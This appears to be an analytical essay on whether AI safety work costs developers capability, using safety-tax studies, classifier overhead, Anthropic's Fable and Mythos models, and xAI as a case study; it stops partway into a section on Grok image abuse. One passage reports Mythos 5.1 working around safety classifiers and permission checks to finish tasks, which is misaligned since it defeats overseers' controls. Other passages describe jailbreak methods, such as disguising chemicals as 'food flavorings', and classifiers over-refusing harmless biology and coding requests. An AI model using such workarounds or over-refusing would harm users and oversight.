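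A White House memorandum of April 2026 said that distilled models "do not replicate the full performance of the original". Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replied that this was no longer always true, citing the cybersecurity skills of Zhipu's GLM 5.1. A distilled model could therefore outperform the original in some areas, but most of the benefit of distillation still depends on someone else training a better model first. For this reason, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, argue that the current lag is a poor guide to how Chinese developers would do if American ones slowed down.

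### DeepSeek and GPT-5

DeepSeek is the best-known case of a developer making up for a lack of compute. According to Live in the Future, it trained V3, the base model for R1, on 2,048 Nvidia chips for about eight weeks (2.79 million chip-hours), at an estimated cost of $5.58 million. R1 nearly matched OpenAI's o1 on some benchmarks, and Epoch AI speculates that o1 took about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, ten times as much as R1.

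Timing explains some of that tenfold difference. The guess for o1 assumes that OpenAI built it on GPT-4o, which came out seven months before V3. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three to ten a year, it falls by a factor of two to four in seven months. The remaining factor of about three to five would then have to come from DeepSeek's own ingenuity, whatever it learned from other models, and error in the guess for o1.

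DeepSeek, the developer best known for using little compute, later fell further behind and evidently wanted much more of it. By SCSP's approximate figures, the gap between the best American and Chinese models grew from 3 points in January 2025 to 9 in November. ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* reports that a training run failed in mid-2025, that the company postponed work on generating images and other media because it was short of compute and cash, and that in April 2026 it began seeking outside money, partly to train larger models. In June it raised $7.4 billion, about 1,300 times the quoted cost of training V3.

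GPT-5 is a harder case for the premise, because OpenAI had plenty of compute and very likely used less of it to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5. GPT-5 still scores 0.56 higher on Ho and colleagues' scale, about a year of progress at the frontier. Epoch AI found that most of the best models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute. One of them, OpenAI's o3, scores 0.91 higher than GPT-4. Tripling the compute should add only about 0.18, so about four-fifths of that gain must have come from better methods and data, above all the training of reasoning models. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth used more than three times GPT-4's compute but did not clearly beat its rivals.

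OpenAI still needed compute, however. Its growing research budget paid for the experiments that made the new training methods work. Epoch AI predicted that training runs would grow again once OpenAI had learned to use these methods on larger models. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has since said that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on 100,000 Nvidia chips (PC Gamer, *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest*). That suggests a very large run, although the number of chips doesn't show how long they ran.

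The premise therefore looks doubtful if "compute" means the operations in the final training run, and much more plausible if it means all the compute a developer uses for research. The second version is harder to test, since Epoch AI says it doesn't have enough data to track developers' total compute budgets over time.

### The missing variable

The equation used by Mertens and colleagues has no term for safety research. If alignment work raises or lowers the test scores of a company's models, the effect shows up in the developer term, which also reflects the company's data, its engineers and anything it has distilled from others. If a company does much more safety work on one model than on the next, the effect of that difference shows up in the model term. If its safety work grows in step with its compute, the equation attributes any effect on the score to compute. The equation doesn't include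 chips that safety researchers use outside the training run.

The developer terms for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are 0.81, 0.74 and 0.89, although the companies differ greatly in how much safety research they do. These estimates are too imprecise to show that the research makes no difference to capability, because the data include only a handful of models from each company and the standard errors are around 0.7. If safety work made a developer's compute only half as effective, which would be a huge loss, the developer's term would fall by 0.79 × log₁₀(2), or 0.24, about a third of the standard error.

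## Whether safety work costs or adds capability

The easiest way to test whether a developer loses much capability by skipping safety work is to compare the same model with and without safety training. Researchers have run several such experiments. The best known, by OpenAI's alignment team in 2022, suggested that a developer who skips the work could lose a great deal of capability.

### InstructGPT's exchange rate

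In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) worked with GPT-3, a family of models that OpenAI had trained only to continue text. When they asked the largest version, with 175 billion parameters, what a list in a short program was for, it produced four multiple-choice options and no answer. About 40 contractors wrote examples of good answers and ranked the models' attempts. The team used these to tune the models, first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning from human feedback, and called the results InstructGPT. People preferred the answers of a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the untuned GPT-3, which was about 135 times larger. When both models had 175 billion parameters, people preferred the tuned one 85% of the time.

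This means a developer could please its customers with either a little alignment work or a great deal more compute. Ouyang and colleagues measured compute in petaflop/s-days, each equal to 10¹⁵ operations a second for a day. Training GPT-3 took 3,640 of them. Tuning a model of that size took 60, plus 4.9 for the imitation step, for a total of less than 2% of the original training. If the small model learned from the same amount of text, it took about 27 petaflop/s-days to train and another half to tune. People therefore preferred the answers from 27.5 petaflop/s-days with alignment work to those from 3,640 without it. These figures leave out the reward model, failed experiments and the contractors' pay, but a developer that skipped the alignment work would have needed well over a hundred times the compute to make up for it.

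Ouyang and colleagues limited their conclusion about this rate to their own customers' mix of tasks, in which nearly half the requests were for new pieces of writing. On a hard science exam, tuning probably couldn't have made up for a hundredfold difference in model size. Some of the gain also came from drawing out abilities that GPT-3 already had. When the researchers added a few worked examples to the large untuned model's prompt, the tuned model of the same size won 71% of the comparisons instead of 85%.

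The tuned models were safer in some ways but not in others. When they had to work from a given text, they made things up in 21% of answers, compared with 41% for GPT-3. But when the researchers told them to be toxic, they were much more toxic than GPT-3, because they were better at following instructions.

*From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, treats this kind of tuning as a standard stage of training and notes that modern systems often learn from millions of examples, where InstructGPT had about 13,000. A developer with no alignment researchers can get most of the benefit by following the published papers. The premise therefore depends on how much capability the next piece of alignment research would add, and there seems to be no public estimate of that for a frontier model. InstructGPT does show that alignment research can produce a gain that a hundredfold increase in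 size did not. A developer that leaves such research to its rivals relies on them to keep publishing it.

### Lower scores after safety training

Tuning also made GPT-3 worse at some things, including reading comprehension and translation from French to English. Researchers call this loss an alignment tax, a term that also covers the money and time a developer spends to make a model safer. Ouyang and colleagues worried that a large tax would encourage people to use more capable but unaligned models. They recovered most of the loss by mixing in some of the original training text during tuning, although the model still lagged on translation and two reading tests. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes later work that found similar losses. The best remedy in that work was to merge the parameters of models from before and after tuning,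 but a slight loss remained.

The problem reappeared in reasoning models. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained each of three downloadable 32-billion-parameter reasoning models on 1,000 harmful requests paired with safe replies. In one version of the training data, every reply was a short, fixed piece of reasoning followed by a refusal. The other version, SafeChain, contained long reasoning about each request. The team then tested the models on GPQA's graduate-level science questions and on 1,000 new harmful requests. Each cell below gives the percentage of science questions answered correctly, followed by the percentage of harmful requests answered harmfully.

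| Model | Before | After short refusals | After SafeChain |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | 58.6 / 60.4 | 35.4 / 0.8 | 51.5 / 30.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 55.6 / 50.7 | 40.4 / 6.3 | 54.5 / 42.1 |
| LIMO-32B | 49.5 / 29.5 | 34.8 / 1.2 | 41.4 / 30.5 |

Training on short refusals made all three models much safer but much worse at science. The average score of s1.1-32B on three tests, two of them in mathematics, fell from 63.4% to 32.5%, below the 40.8% of the model it was trained from. Ten minutes of safety training on eight chips had erased the entire gain from reasoning training. SafeChain lowered scores less but also improved safety less. With SafeChain, LIMO-32B lost eight points in science and became no safer.

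These losses are large, but the method was crude. The short refusals may have taught the models to stop reasoning early, and the training included nothing to maintain their other skills, a role that the original text had roughly played for InstructGPT. Huang and colleagues point out that DeepSeek described the last stage of R1's training as improving helpfulness and harmlessness while also refining its reasoning. But DeepSeek may have aimed for less safety, since other researchers reported getting past R1's refusals in all their automated attempts.

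The distilled DeepSeek model lost only about one point with SafeChain. Huang and colleagues suspect the loss was small because SafeChain came from a related DeepSeek model, so its examples resembled the way the distilled model already reasoned. Later researchers have tried several ways to lower the tax. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a method that freezes the parameters most important for reasoning during safety training. *SAVeR²* (November 2026) starts with examples of reasoning about safety, picks training cases of moderate difficulty and then rewards the model for answers that a program can check. The paper defines the tax as the drop in reasoning performance from before safety training to after it.

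Young (2026), in *What Is the Alignment Tax?*, offers a theory of why the tax varies so much. It assumes that a model represents properties such as safety and skill as directions in a space of many dimensions. Making the model safer moves it in one direction, and its capabilities occupy a set of others. If θ is the angle between the safety direction and that set, then

tax rate = cos²θ

The rate is zero at 90 degrees, where the two have nothing in common, 25% at 60 degrees, and 100% at zero degrees. According to this theory, how much capability safety training removes depends on how much the change it makes overlaps with skills the developer wants to keep. The theory fits the contrast between short refusals and SafeChain, although Huang and colleagues didn't measure any angles.

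None of these experiments measures the tax for a frontier model, whose developer has far more data and time to balance safety against capability. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) concludes that researchers should measure safety and usefulness together and shouldn't assume that improving safety must reduce usefulness. Frontier developers are well placed to measure both. Anthropic already makes "helpful-only" versions of its models for safety tests, and running ordinary benchmarks on these and the safety-trained versions would measure the tax directly.

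### The running cost of safeguards

Safeguards don't change the model's parameters, so their overhead is easier to isolate. Anthropic's main safeguard against requests for help with weapons is a set of classifiers, small models that screen both requests and answers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the first generation added 23.7% to the computing needed each time the model ran. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the first generation cut the success rate of jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round a model's restrictions, from 86% to 4.4%.

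The next version at first needed more compute. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, found that attackers could disguise a harmful answer, for instance by getting the model to call chemicals "food flavorings". They replaced the separate checks on questions and answers with one classifier that reads both together, which raised the compute used for screening by half. They then reduced it in two steps. First, they had a small classifier check everything and pass only the suspicious tenth to a larger one. Together with newer models and other improvements, this cut the compute 5.4-fold. Second, they replaced the small classifier with a probe, a simple formula applied to numbers that the main model has already computed in writing its answer, which cut the compute about eightfold again.

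Starting from 23.7%, these steps give roughly 36%, then 7%, then a little under 1%, which agrees with Anthropic's figure of about 1%. For every $1 billion a developer spends running its models, the cost of the safeguard has fallen from $237 million to about $10 million. Paid testers spent more than 1,700 hours attacking the final system without finding a jailbreak that worked on all the test questions. The 1% figure is for classifiers that look for content about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and safeguards that cover more subjects may cost more.

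Safety research can also reduce the compute that safety measures need. Probes build on interpretability research, which studies what goes on inside a model, and they greatly reduced the compute one company used to screen for weapons-related content. But a developer that never did this screening wouldn't have used that compute in the first place.

### Refusals of harmless requests

Safeguards also block people who mean no harm. The first classifiers refused an extra 0.38% of a sample of 5,000 real conversations. In a month of tests on real traffic, the later system flagged 0.05% of exchanges.

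The rate was much higher for Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026. Anthropic offers the same model to the public as Fable, with strict safeguards, and to vetted organisations as Mythos, with looser ones. When a classifier flags a request to Fable 5, an older, weaker model answers instead. Anthropic reported at the launch that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. The share varied widely between customers because the company had sent almost all biology questions to the weaker model. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that Fable 5 cost twice as much as Anthropic's Opus models, so a biologist whose questions all went to Opus had little reason to pay for it.

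Anthropic has since lowered the rate. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes an August update that cut such diversions in biology by about 85%, although most professional research in the field still went to the weaker model. ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 ‘sets a new standard for coding’* reports that the next version, in September, cut false alarms about cybersecurity by 60%. The rate can also rise, as it did after Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards in June. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the technique more than 99% of the time but also stopped more routine coding (Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026)).

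Because Fable and Mythos have identical parameters, any difference between their scores comes from the safeguards. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the 5.1 models, Mythos scored 60.9% and Fable 55.8% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of long technical tasks. Each score has a standard error of up to two points, so the true gap could be much smaller or larger than five points. Fable 5.1 still beat Anthropic's own Opus 5 (52.3%) and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (37.3%). Fable's score had risen about 14 points in the twelve weeks since the previous version, and at that pace a five-point gain takes about a month.

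On some tasks the safeguards block every attempt. The blogger thezvi reports in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that Mythos 5 scored 84 to 93% on ProgramBench, where a model has to rebuild a program from its finished form, but that Fable's classifiers block the tasks. Opus 4.8, which took over when Fable 5 could not answer, scored 79 to 88%. The Batch's *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* concludes that the classifiers make it awkward to rank models, because a score without them describes a product the public can't use, and Anthropic can change a score with them at any time by adjusting them.

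### Delay and researchers' time

In April 2026, Anthropic gave its first Mythos model to a small group of security organisations and held it back from everyone else until it had better safeguards. It released a model of that class to the public on 9 June, about two months later. If a tenfold advantage in compute is equivalent to an eight-month lead, as Ho and colleagues' figures imply, a two-month delay is equivalent to a 1.8-fold disadvantage in compute. For a company in a close race, that is a far greater handicap than a 1% rise in running costs.

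Safety work probably caused less than two months of delay. Fable 5 cost less than half as much to use as the April model, so Anthropic may have needed some of that time to make it affordable. The company could also keep using the April model internally and training its successors, so a late release may not have delayed the next model.

A developer can release a model sooner by accepting more refusals. Anthropic says it blocked nearly all biology requests at first because waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by "weeks or months". It could then improve the classifier while customers in other fields used the model.

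A developer can also assign more people to its safeguards so that they block fewer customers and use less compute. In the month before the launch, Anthropic moved staff from other teams and doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on safeguards against cyberattacks. It gave no headcount, and the value of the work they left undone is even harder to estimate. But the later drop in biology refusals came from people rewriting the classifier's rules with expert advice and retraining it. A developer that cuts its safety staff but keeps its safeguards will probably block more customers and use more compute.

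### Which safety work pays

A company that cared only about sales would still do a good deal of alignment work, because customers want a model that follows instructions, keeps to the task, doesn't invent facts and doesn't claim to have finished a job that it hasn't. FrontierCode, a test based on real software changes, fails any solution that alters a file outside the task, even if the change is correct, so keeping to the task counts as part of the capability it measures. According to Anthropic's system card, Fable 5.1's score on the test peaked at a medium level of effort and fell at higher levels because the model made more small changes that nobody had requested.

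Some safeguards also have commercial value. Companies that let a model read their email want protection against prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in a message or web page. Fable 5's classifiers also look for attempts to copy the model through distillation. Anthropic says copied models could spread dangerous abilities without safeguards, but blocking copies also protects its lead over cheaper rivals, so a developer with no interest in safety would want to do the same.

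Customers have much less reason to pay for work that protects other people. A company that buys a coding assistant gets nothing from a classifier that stops strangers from making pathogens, and would sometimes be better off without it. Tests for dangerous capabilities and published safety frameworks don't improve the model. *The perilous state of frontier AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites a consistent finding from Stanford's 2026 AI Index that the leading developers consistently report results on capability benchmarks but leave most safety benchmarks blank. Outside comparisons of safety might give buyers a reason to care about it. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, ranks four leading models by what it would cost an attacker to jailbreak them reliably for chemical, biological or cyber attacks. But most victims of such an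 attack would be people who never bought the model.

There is also little commercial demand for research on hidden or rare misconduct, although it is more central to alignment. While monitoring its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found the model working around safety classifiers and faulty permission checks to complete users' tasks in fewer than 0.01% of the responses it examined. Customers would rarely see this, and those who did might be pleased that the task was completed. They may come to value evidence that a model is honest when unobserved if they begin to delegate weeks of work that they can't check, but so far a developer can do well on every common benchmark without such evidence.

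The premise is therefore wrong about the alignment work that customers notice, though any competent product team would do that work without calling it safety. It is mostly right about misuse safeguards, tests for dangerous abilities and research on hidden faults. By Anthropic's figures, a rival that skipped these would save about 1% of the compute used to run its models, assuming its safeguards would have been as efficient as Anthropic's. It would also gain perhaps five points on a test like Terminal-Bench and release a model with dangerous abilities up to two months sooner. It could also sell to the biologists and security researchers Anthropic turns away. The earlier release would be its main gain, but this lead should shrink as better classifiers allow developers to release such models sooner.

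## xAI as a test of the argument

xAI comes closer than any other company to the developer that the argument describes. It has built data centres faster than its rivals, and a former employee has accused it of doing no safety work at all. It is a messy test, because its chips, staff and sources of data all changed within a few months. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, bought xAI in February 2026 and renamed it SpaceXAI in July, so its recent documents carry the newer name.

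### Two data centres

xAI built its first large data centre, Colossus 1 in Memphis, Tennessee, in 122 days. Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou (2025), in *xAI's Colossus 2*, put its stock at about 200,000 of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips and 30,000 of the newer GB200s. They judged it the largest single cluster then in full operation, leaving aside Google, which spreads its training over several sites. But it had only about 300 megawatts of power, and OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic all had gigawatt sites under construction.

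Work on Colossus 2 began on 7 March 2025, when xAI bought a warehouse in the same city. By 22 August, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues could count 119 chillers there, enough to cool about 110,000 GB200s. OpenAI and its partners took 15 months to reach the same stage at a site of their own. xAI saved time on power by buying a disused plant across the state border in Mississippi, where regulators let it run gas turbines for up to a year without a permit. Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX's IPO filing* gives a cost of $2.7 million per megawatt for the first parts of Colossus 2, about a quarter of the industry norm, though this presumably leaves out the chips.

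xAI gained an advantage in compute by building quickly and cheaply, and skipping safety research did not contribute to it. A developer with a large alignment team could have hired the same builders.

### Grok 3 and Grok 4

xAI released Grok 3 in February 2025. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, judged its reasoning to be around the level of OpenAI's strongest models and slightly better than DeepSeek-R1's. He found this "quite incredible" for a team that had started from scratch about a year earlier, according to Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*. Independent testing broadly supports him. Epoch AI's *Grok-3 mini* gives the smaller version of the model 140 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, when the leader, OpenAI's o1, had about 143. Epoch AI found that the best score was rising by 14 points a year, so the smaller Grok was two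 or three months behind.

Grok 4 followed in July 2025. It took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, more than ten times as much as the previous version, according to *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior*. The Verge cited an estimated cost of $490 million. xAI announced a score of 44.4% on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, compared with 26.9% for Google's best model. The 44.4%, however, came from Grok 4 Heavy, which runs several AI agents on the same problem. Scientific American also noted that xAI's results were not yet on the exam's own leaderboard.

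### Falling behind and catching up

xAI fell behind the leading developers despite carrying out the largest known training run. Its last model before July 2026, Grok 4.3, scores 38 on Artificial Analysis's index, about 22 points below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at that time. Grok 4.3's size may explain part of the gap. Musk has disclosed that the next model, Grok 4.5, has 1.5 trillion parameters, three times as many as Grok 4.3. If a published figure of 1.7 trillion for Grok 4 is right, xAI moved to a much smaller model between Grok 4 and Grok 4.3, and Grok 4.3 is a poor guide to what xAI could build with its chips.

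Grok 4.5 came out on 8 July and scored 54 (Artificial Analysis, *SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 scores 54 to place fourth*, 2026), higher than every Google model. Five weeks later, Grok 4.6 scored 61, level with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and behind only two Anthropic models (Artificial Analysis, 2026). One of those, Fable 5, scored one point higher and had come out nine weeks before Grok 4.6. The July and August scores aren't strictly comparable, because Artificial Analysis raised Grok 4.5's score by two points in between.

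| Model | Test | Grok's score | Rival's score | Who ran the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 mini (February 2025) | Epoch Capabilities Index | 140 | 143 (o1) | Epoch AI |
| Grok 4 Heavy (July 2025) | Humanity's Last Exam | 44.4% | 26.9% (Gemini) | xAI |
| Grok 4.5 (July 2026) | Artificial Analysis index | 54 | 60 (Fable 5) | Artificial Analysis |
| Grok 4.6 (August 2026) | Artificial Analysis index | 61 | 63 (Claude Opus 5) | Artificial Analysis |
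| Grok 4.7 (September 2026) | AA-Briefcase, long office projects | 1,657 | 1,678 (Fable 5.1) | Artificial Analysis |

In August, Musk predicted that Grok 4.7 would "exceed all current models", Axios reported. Anthropic had released Fable 5.1 by the time Grok 4.7 arrived on 21 September. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026) compares four models on seven tests. Grok 4.7 came first on two, circuit design and legal work. Fable 5.1 came first on four, with an especially large lead on Terminal-Bench 4.0, by 57.9% to 38.0%. The comparison seems fair to Anthropic, whose own figure for Fable 5.1 on that test is slightly lower. But the main table omits OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which tied with Fable 5.1 for first place on a revised version of Artificial Analysis's index that month, according to The Code.

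The AA-Briefcase ratings in the last row use the Elo system from chess. On the usual Elo scale, Fable 5.1's 21-point lead means it would win about 53% of head-to-head comparisons with Grok 4.7, so the two models were nearly equal on long office projects. Grok 4.7 was still well behind on long technical tasks.

### xAI's own tests and other people's

SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) identifies who ran many of the tests. Grok 4.6 came first on an internal set of tasks that xAI's engineers face and on CursorBench, which belongs to Cursor, an AI programming company that SpaceX was buying. On tests run by unrelated companies, it led in legal work and in questions about office documents, but scored 26.0% on Terminal-Bench 3.0, where Anthropic's Opus 5 scored 43.5%.

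A lead on a single test can be short-lived. In July, SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) ranked Grok 4.5 first on SWE-Marathon, a test of very long programming jobs, with 29% against 26% for Anthropic's Opus 4.8. A month later, xAI published results from a revised version of the test, run by the outside firm Abundant AI. Grok 4.5 still scored 29%, but Opus 4.8 scored 49% and Grok 4.5 came last of eight models. Either the revision fixed something that had held the other models back, or they had been run badly in the first round.

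The results on made-up facts also look contradictory. xAI reported that Grok 4.5 made unsupported claims in 0.98% of answers, a lower rate than either rival it tested. Artificial Analysis found that the model's hallucination rate had risen from 25% to 54% since Grok 4.3, while its accuracy rose from 35% to 52%. The tests differ, so both results may be correct, but a customer who saw only xAI's figure would get the wrong idea of how Grok 4.5 responds to questions it can't answer correctly.

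Handy AI's *Model Drop* reports that Cursor withdrew its CursorBench results from the launch of Grok 4.5 after disclosing that a copy of its own code had accidentally got into the training data. Grok 4.6 extends the same model, so its first place on a later version of the test is somewhat suspect unless Cursor removed the affected tasks. For these reasons, Artificial Analysis's index is better evidence of how close xAI came to the frontier than any of the company's first places.

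### Safety staff and model cards

*X-odus* (Nolan, 2026) reports that six of xAI's 12 founders had left by 11 February 2026. One of the last to leave was Jimmy Ba, who led both research and safety. This combined role suggests that safety had little independent standing, though it doesn't show how many people worked on it.

That same week, Musk reorganised the company into four areas, none of which was safety: the Grok chatbot, coding, video generation and a project to run a software company with AI agents. Bloomberg Law's *Musk Restructures xAI's Teams After Co-Founders Depart* (2026) reports that he told staff, "If you are moving faster, you will be the leader." The structure fits what Musk has told critics, that safety is everyone's job at xAI.

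Those critics included former employees who had spoken anonymously to The Verge. The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns* reports that one described people growing disillusioned with the company's focus on sexual content and its lack of safety standards. Another said that Musk had pushed to make the model less restricted because he regarded safety measures as censorship. Former employees can have grievances, and Musk said that he had parted with some people to "improve speed of execution". The accusation that xAI did no safety work is too strong if taken literally, since the company had published model cards for Grok 4 and 4.1. But two sources independently described a lack of safety standards, and Musk's plan for the company included no safety team.

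xAI has become quicker to publish its tests. When Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*, criticised the company, it claimed to have tested Grok 4 internally, and it published a card only later. The card for Grok 4.5 is dated six days after the model's release. The card for Grok 4.6 has the same date as the release, though Forkast's *Grok 4.6 Matches GPT-5.6 Sol on Composite Intelligence* (2026) reported a day later that there was none, so xAI may have posted it late. Five days after that date, xAI corrected four sets of results, including those on self-harm and honesty.

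The cards' emphasis has changed too. In April, xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) set out to assess the model's safety in two areas, malicious use and loss of control, and added tests of dangerous capabilities. By July, xAI said the main purpose of its card was to describe what the model can do, although it kept many safety tests.

These tests are not alignment research. On xAI's measure of whether a model lies under pressure, the lying rate rose from 0.67% for Grok 4.5 to 1.90% for Grok 4.6. Both rates are low, and other safety results improved. A developer with an alignment team would want to find out why the rate had nearly tripled in a month, but the card doesn't explain the increase. xAI's cards are mostly evidence of testing, and running an existing test takes far fewer people than explaining its results.

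### Renting Colossus 1 to Anthropic

In May 2026, xAI's parent company leased all of Colossus 1 to Anthropic, a competitor that Musk had called "misanthropic" three months earlier. The agreements run to May 2029 at $1.25 billion a month, with a reduced fee for the first two months, and either side can end them with 90 days' notice, according to SpaceX's prospectus as quoted in Willison (2026). At the full rate, the rent is $3.75 billion a quarter, more than the $2.47 billion that SpaceX's AI business had lost in a single quarter, according to The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month*.

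The lease looks like an admission that xAI couldn't use its chips, and Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design* gives a technical reason. It cites a report by the South Korean investment bank Mirae Asset and describes a site with about 150,000 H100s, 50,000 H200s and 20,000 GB200s. When a developer trains one model across all of these chips, every chip has to finish a step before any can begin the next, so the fastest sit idle until the slowest finish. Answering customers' questions doesn't need such close coordination, which would make the site more useful to Anthropic than to xAI.

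The same account puts xAI's utilisation at 11%, compared with 40% or more at Meta and Google. If these figures measure the same thing, xAI's 220,000 chips did about as much useful work as 60,000 would have done at 40%. The 11% is hard to interpret, because weak demand, inefficient use or both could explain it. Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* notes this and traces the figure to a report in The Information about all of xAI's chips. The mix of chips can't be the whole explanation, because xAI could have trained on the 150,000 H100s alone, and it had trained Grok 3 on 100,000 chips.

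A company can also have good commercial reasons to rent out chips that work well. Anthropic had planned for its revenue and usage to grow tenfold in a year, but in the first quarter they grew at an annual rate of 80-fold. It was desperate for capacity and could pay a high price. xAI had a newer site for its own work, and *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal* (Willison, 2026) reports Musk's statement that training had already moved there. Musk had an interest in saying so, but the prospectus also placed the training of Grok 5 at Colossus 2. Grok 4.5, xAI's biggest improvement in 2026, came out two months after the lease began.

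The lease does show that Grok had too few users to fill the data centres. Harrison Rolfes of the research firm PitchBook told Axios that Colossus 1 had capacity that Grok's user base "never grew into". Anthropic later booked space in Colossus 2 as well, and Google began renting chips from xAI for $920 million a month, according to Forkast. These deals are slight evidence against the premise that compute is the main driver of capability. A company confident that more chips would put it in first place would be reluctant to rent so many to the leader, unless it needed the money to build the next site.

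### Other explanations for Grok's progress

Grok 4.5's larger size must have helped. If xAI kept the amount of text the same and the parameters used for each token tripled along with the total, training took three times as much compute. By Ho and colleagues' estimate of the value of compute, that is worth about four months of progress at the frontier, and more text would have added to this. But other things also changed with Grok 4.5, so it is impossible to credit compute with the whole jump.

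The most obvious contributor besides compute is Cursor, which SpaceX agreed to buy for $60 billion. Constellation Research's *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5* (2026) reports that xAI trained the model with the Cursor team. Handy AI puts the data from programmers' use of Cursor at trillions of tokens. These records show what programmers asked for and what happened next, so they are close to ideal for training a coding model, and no amount of compute would have produced them. The title of Peers's *SpaceX Makes AI Advances, With a Little Help From Cursor* gives Cursor part of the credit. Grok 4.5's strengths in coding and office tasks fit this explanation, though xAI would have aimed for those strengths anyway because businesses pay for them.

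Talent explains xAI's early models better than its later ones. The company's founders included researchers from Google and Microsoft, and it also hired from OpenAI. Half of the founders had left before xAI caught up in 2026, so keeping its founding team can't explain why it caught up, although Cursor's engineers had joined the work by then.

xAI could also use other developers' published methods, such as the Transformer and the simpler reinforcement learning that DeepSeek described a month before Grok 3 appeared. xAI's safety training also relies on published work. According to the Grok 4.6 card, it includes reinforcement learning from human feedback, which alignment researchers at other companies developed. xAI may have done little alignment research of its own, but it still needed some of the results.

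Rivals' models may have contributed more directly. SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026) reports that xAI used Grok 4.5 to write many of the examples for fine-tuning Grok 4.6. An earlier stage of training also used model-generated data, and the card does not identify the model that produced it. Cursor has long offered models from Anthropic and OpenAI, so records of its users' work could contain those models' answers even if xAI never set out to copy them. SpaceXAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* lists another source that rivals lack: more than a million hours of video, including clips from Musk's social network X.

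### Developers with more and less compute

Comparing xAI with other developers might help separate the effect of compute from that of other factors. Artificial Analysis (2026) compared several leading models in mid-July 2026. Google's score is from the previous week.

| Developer | Access to compute | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Short of capacity; renting Colossus 1 | 60 |
| OpenAI | Gigawatt site under construction in 2025 | 59 |
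| Moonshot | Limited by American chip export controls | 57 |
| xAI | Colossus 2, after renting out Colossus 1 | 54 |
| Google | Trains across several large sites | below 54 |
| Meta | Gigawatt site under construction in 2025 | 51 |

The ranking doesn't follow compute. In September 2025, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expected xAI's capacity at a single site to overtake both Meta's and Anthropic's within weeks, but the following July xAI ranked ahead of Meta and behind Anthropic. Moonshot, with much less access to chips than the American companies, beat xAI by three points. Mistral, a French developer with far less compute than the largest companies, had no model among the leaders in the comparison, as the premise about compute would predict. However, a rough ranking by data centre is weak evidence of how many operations went into each model. Anthropic, for instance, was mainly short of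 chips to serve customers and may have had plenty for training.

The order doesn't follow the amount of safety research either. Anthropic and OpenAI do a lot of it and came first and second, but Google also does a lot and trailed xAI. The six developers differ in money, data, talent and release dates, so you can find a pair of them to support almost any theory. Meta's position a month later would have supported a different conclusion, because Meta and xAI both released much stronger models in the same week of August.

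xAI does refute one strong claim, that a developer must do extensive safety research of its own to build a model near the frontier. A single case is enough for that. It doesn't establish that neglect helped. When former employees described a company without safety standards, they also described one that was stuck behind its rivals. It caught up during a period in which it was publishing safety tests more promptly, and Grok 4.7 came with new safeguards. Safety work probably didn't cause the recovery, but the timing gives no support to the idea that neglect did.

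Neglecting safety research probably saved xAI little time. A developer that moved a fifth of its training compute to safety research would be set back about 25 days, according to Ho and colleagues' figures. When Grok 4.6 came within a point of Fable 5, xAI was nine weeks behind a company that does far more safety research.

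## What happens to developers that neglect safety

A developer that neglects safety may build a strong model, as xAI did, and then lose its position among leading developers because of what people do with the model. Regulators could block it, courts could award damages, and customers, staff or investors could leave. xAI has already faced most of these pressures. In late 2025 and early 2026, people used Grok to make millions of sexualized images, many of real people who had not consented.

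### Three million images

X added Grok's image editor to its social network in late 2025 (Popular AI, 2026, *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation*). A user could take a photo a stranger had posted, ask Grok to undress the person in it, and share the result on the same site.

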